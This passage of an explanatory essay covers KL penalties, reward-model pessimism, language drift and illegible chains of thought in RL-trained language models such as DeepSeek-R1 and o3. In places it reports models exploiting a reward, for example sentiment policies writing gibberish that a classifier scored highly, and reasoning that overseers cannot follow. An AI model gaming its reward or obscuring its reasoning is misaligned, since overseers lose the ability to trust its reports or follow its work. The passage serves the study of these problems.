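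Xu and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter policies against both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to the human summary | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
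| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

For comparison, the supervised model's summaries won 25.6% of the time. Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, much as in 2020. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward model improved slightly without a penalty, although it ended 114 nats from the reference model. This is good evidence for the range reading and against the idea that distance from the reference model is harmful in itself. But the policy's summaries were not clearly better than those from ordinary training with a penalty, winning 40.8% of the time compared with 40.2%.

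A policy can also be 114 nats from the reference model and still write ordinary language. Suppose it always writes the same 40-token summary of a post, and the reference model gave each token a probability of 10%. The KL divergence is then 40 × log 10, or about 92 nats, even if the summary is ordinary. The PET policy may have moved so far partly by losing variety, which the win rate doesn't measure.

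It is not obvious why PET worked so far from the supervised model. Picking the best of 64 summaries moves at most about 3.2 nats from that model, so PET corrected errors in text quite close to it. The theoretical guarantee covers only policies that pick among samples in this way. The same few errors may matter at both distances. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model favored long responses and the pessimistic one hardly did.

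PET also raised the average probability of positive sentiment in film reviews to 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a penalty. That result is weak evidence of fluency, because the 2022 policy that wrote "charm, charm, charm" also had a nearly perfect sentiment score.

### Reasoning without a KL penalty

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so strange text can't easily exploit the reward. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 math problems. They left out the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length may move far from its starting point and that there is no need to prevent this.

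The model wrote 16 responses to each problem. A correct answer earned 1 and any other response −1, and training compared each reward with those of the other responses:

advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school math exam, rose from near zero to 50%.

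The model still produced some gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, which the team traced to how the algorithm averaged its updates. Every response had the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token response counted only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. Training therefore did little to discourage nonsense in long, wrong responses. The team gave every token the same weight, which made training more stable, and penalized responses longer than 16,384 tokens.

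A correctness reward can thus indirectly discourage gibberish that leads to wrong answers. But *DAPO* doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty or measure how readable the reasoning was. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason at even greater length, also omits the penalty.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without any supervised examples of reasoning, and used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the current policy. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the reference model changed about 25 times and the penalty did not limit the total drift.

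The model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward covered only the answer's correctness and the response's format, and the pretrained model had learned from text in both languages.

For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Math scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

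Language mixing fits the selection reading fairly well, because the model was combining languages it had already learned. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages, so it is unclear whether the mixing counts as drift from human usage.

Fluency also depended on settings other than the penalty. In DeepSeek-R1's last round of training, the team lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7, which made the model pick unlikely tokens less often. Higher temperatures had produced incoherent text at that stage.

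### Staying close without help

Reinforcement learning sometimes keeps a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and tool use. They rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. As the model improved on each new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised training on the same prompts reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but damaged the model's old abilities much more.

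Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning training a model on its own outputs, which are already fairly likely under that model. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in one wording 30% of the time and in a second wording 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If training keeps only the correct answers and preserves their proportions, the model will use the two wordings 75% and 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model will be 0.92 nats. Always using the second wording would be just as correct, but the divergence would be 2.30 nats. They proved that keeping the successful samples in this way always gives the policy closest to the original among those that succeed every time.

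They then proved that, for a yes-or-no reward and under certain conditions, repeated training also ends at the closest fully successful policy that the network can represent. But the sentiment policy that repeated "charm" was also trained on a yes-or-no reward, and it ended far from the closest successful policy, so the proof does not show that a KL penalty is unnecessary for such rewards in general.

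The proof's assumptions probably explain the difference. The proof assumes that each training step keeps the successful samples and fully refits the model to them, which preserves the proportions between successful texts. Ordinary gradient training takes small, partial steps, which can produce the runaway lead that Li and colleagues described, so it may or may not follow the theorem.

The experiments give some support to the proposed cause. Of the four training methods compared on the chemistry questions, the two that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the original model than the two that used outside examples, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. In a small digit-recognition experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. The solution's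 closeness to the original model was apparently what mattered, and reinforcement learning is one way to find a close solution.

But training can only find a solution close to the pretrained model if one exists. A model that already solves a problem half the time can become fully reliable with a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats from the pretrained model, while one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs at least 6.9. A hard task therefore requires a larger change, with more opportunity for the language to change along the way.

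### When new abilities bring new language

Sullivan and Koller studied this possibility in October 2026. They proved three theorems about models that write a reasoning trace and then an answer, where the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. They define language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL(h, π)

Here h is again the distribution of human text, so drift is large when the model no longer gives much probability to things people write.

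The theorems assume that vocabularies and texts are finite, and that human language, the supervised data and every trained model give each possible text a nonzero probability. They also assume that reinforcement learning never lowers the expected reward from one saved version of the model to the next, and that supervised training never makes the model worse at predicting the supervised data.

The first theorem is that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller pair the most likely correct answer with the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. If π₀ is the starting model and π* always produces this odd pair, they consider the mixtures

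πₙ = [1/(n + 1)] π₀ + [n/(n + 1)] π*

At n = 99, the model writes the odd pair at least 99% of the time. As n increases, the reward never falls, because the answers are correct, but the probability of every other reasoning trace approaches zero and the drift grows without limit. The reward therefore does not rule out such a model, though this doesn't show that training would ever find it.

The second theorem is that supervised training allows only limited drift. A model that keeps predicting its training data at least as well as before cannot move arbitrarily far from that data, and the data are a fixed distance from human language. The limit could still be enormous, because it depends partly on the largest ratio of a text's frequency in human language to its frequency in the training data, and that ratio may be huge for some rare sentence.

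The third theorem has the most worrying interpretation. Raising any cap on drift raises the maximum possible reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't fully prevent drift without giving up some performance, and that progress on the hardest tasks will require accepting more drift.

This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The best possible model never gives a wrong answer and people sometimes do, so its drift is infinite by definition, even if all its reasoning is in perfect English. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and reason in the same way as the model, a model that is correct 99.9% of the time has drifted 0.37 nats, and one that is correct 99.9999% of the time only 1.06. Drift approaches infinity as errors disappear, but so slowly that the theorem places little practical limit on readable reasoning.

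Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that when people usually reason incorrectly about a problem, a model that follows the same reasoning with the correct answer must be using the words differently. A model could also write correct reasoning that people rarely produce but can easily follow, as a good textbook does. Sullivan and Koller also say they have not established how much drift is needed for a practically useful gain in reward.

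### Three small models

The experiments address the narrower question of whether drift appears mainly when a task is new to the model. Sullivan and Koller used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model with DAPO's method and, separately, on human-written solutions. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and training method, for a total of 30 runs.

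The researchers also checked how much each model could already do. The pretrained models often answered a problem, then invented and answered more. The scoring program counted only the last answer, so a model could raise its score just by learning to stop after the first one. So when a response contained more than one answer, they recorded whether the first was correct.

To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning trace at ten points and asked three other language models to guess the final answer without seeing the problem. The last column below compares versions with similar accuracy. A negative number means that traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

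| Model | Last answer correct before training | First answer correct, but not the last one counted | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 6% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 1% | 2% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 20% | 41% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Its traces were as legible as those from supervised training. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their traces became harder to follow.

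Each of these runs also drifted in its own way. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at predicting one another's answers than their supervised counterparts were, but the opposite was true for Qwen.

The drift was mild, and the printed examples are readable English. In two of them, the arithmetic is right but the words no longer describe it properly. In the first, a man takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. Llama wrote that the "total cost of the dog" was $100, although the problem gives no price for the dog, and then correctly answered that the grooming cost $70. In the second, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. Gemma wrote that Lily had 100 friends, but correctly gave the combined number as 120.

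These results support the link between new tasks and drift, but three models can't establish it. Qwen also differed from the others in size, pretraining and final accuracy. The legibility test has a weakness too, because even a clear trace is harder to guess from a partial copy if it leaves an important calculation until the last line. A stronger test would be to train one model on problem sets ranging from familiar to very difficult.

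### Illegible reasoning and exploited rewards

Larger models have produced much stranger reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and another reasoning model, QwQ, often reasoned in a mix of nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible.

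Some of this illegibility may have come from how a hosting company ran the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note, repeated the tests of R1 with a different provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original responses had scored above 7. Estimates of how often R1 reasons illegibly are therefore uncertain.

Illegible reasoning can look very much like the gibberish that sentiment models wrote. The sentiment classifier scored the gibberish itself and wrongly gave it a high score. When answers can be checked, however, the program scores only the answer, and its score can be correct even when the reasoning has turned into nonsense. Illegible reasoning alone is therefore not a sign that a model has exploited its reward.

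The illegible parts of a trace may or may not help the model. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found that removing them made the models considerably less accurate, which suggests that they were useful. But the deletion could also have hurt accuracy just by leaving an unfamiliar gap. In a related check on their small models, Sullivan and Koller replaced each trace with one written for a different problem. The original answer became less likely in every case, so those models were using what they had written.

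The text could also be a leftover habit. OpenAI's o3 model once wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. A comment on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that this is probably not an efficient code, since such a code would hardly repeat the same word. On this view, o3's style drifted because nothing in training favored writing like a person.

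Replacing the strange text with plain English would help to tell these cases apart:

| Type of strange text | What the reward scores | Likely effect of plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Text that exploits the reward | The strange text, wrongly | Lower reward, better text |
| Illegible but useful reasoning | The answer, correctly | Worse answers, unless the English carries the same information |
| A leftover habit | The answer, correctly | Little or no change |

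The two failures also need different remedies. A better scorer removes the benefit of exploiting the reward, but it doesn't make reasoning more legible when the scorer is already right about every answer. In that case, developers have to reward readable language directly, as DeepSeek did, or use some method to keep the model close to the pretrained one.

### Weighing the readings

Light training matters with ordinary reward models, which still fail when a policy trains against them for too long, but it doesn't explain every case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million responses in training, compared with two million much shorter texts for the 2019 sentiment policy. It became much better at mathematics with only a very weak KL penalty toward a reference model that changed during training. The kind of reward seems to have mattered more than the amount of training.

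The range reading explains more, and it correctly predicts that a more cautious reward model or an answer checker can make the penalty unnecessary for good results on the task. But even a reward that is never wrong preserves only the qualities it measures, and a model can give a correct answer after writing muddled sentences or mixing languages. The range reading doesn't explain that kind of drift, because the scores were all correct.

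The selection reading predicts this result, since a model can lose any quality that the reward ignores. It also explains why Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, kept its ordinary language. The claim that feedback *only* selects is harder to defend. Llama nearly tripled the share of problems it could solve. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign of new behavior, but it could also mean that training made rare successes common. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to sample the pretrained model many times on each problem and see whether it ever found the solution.
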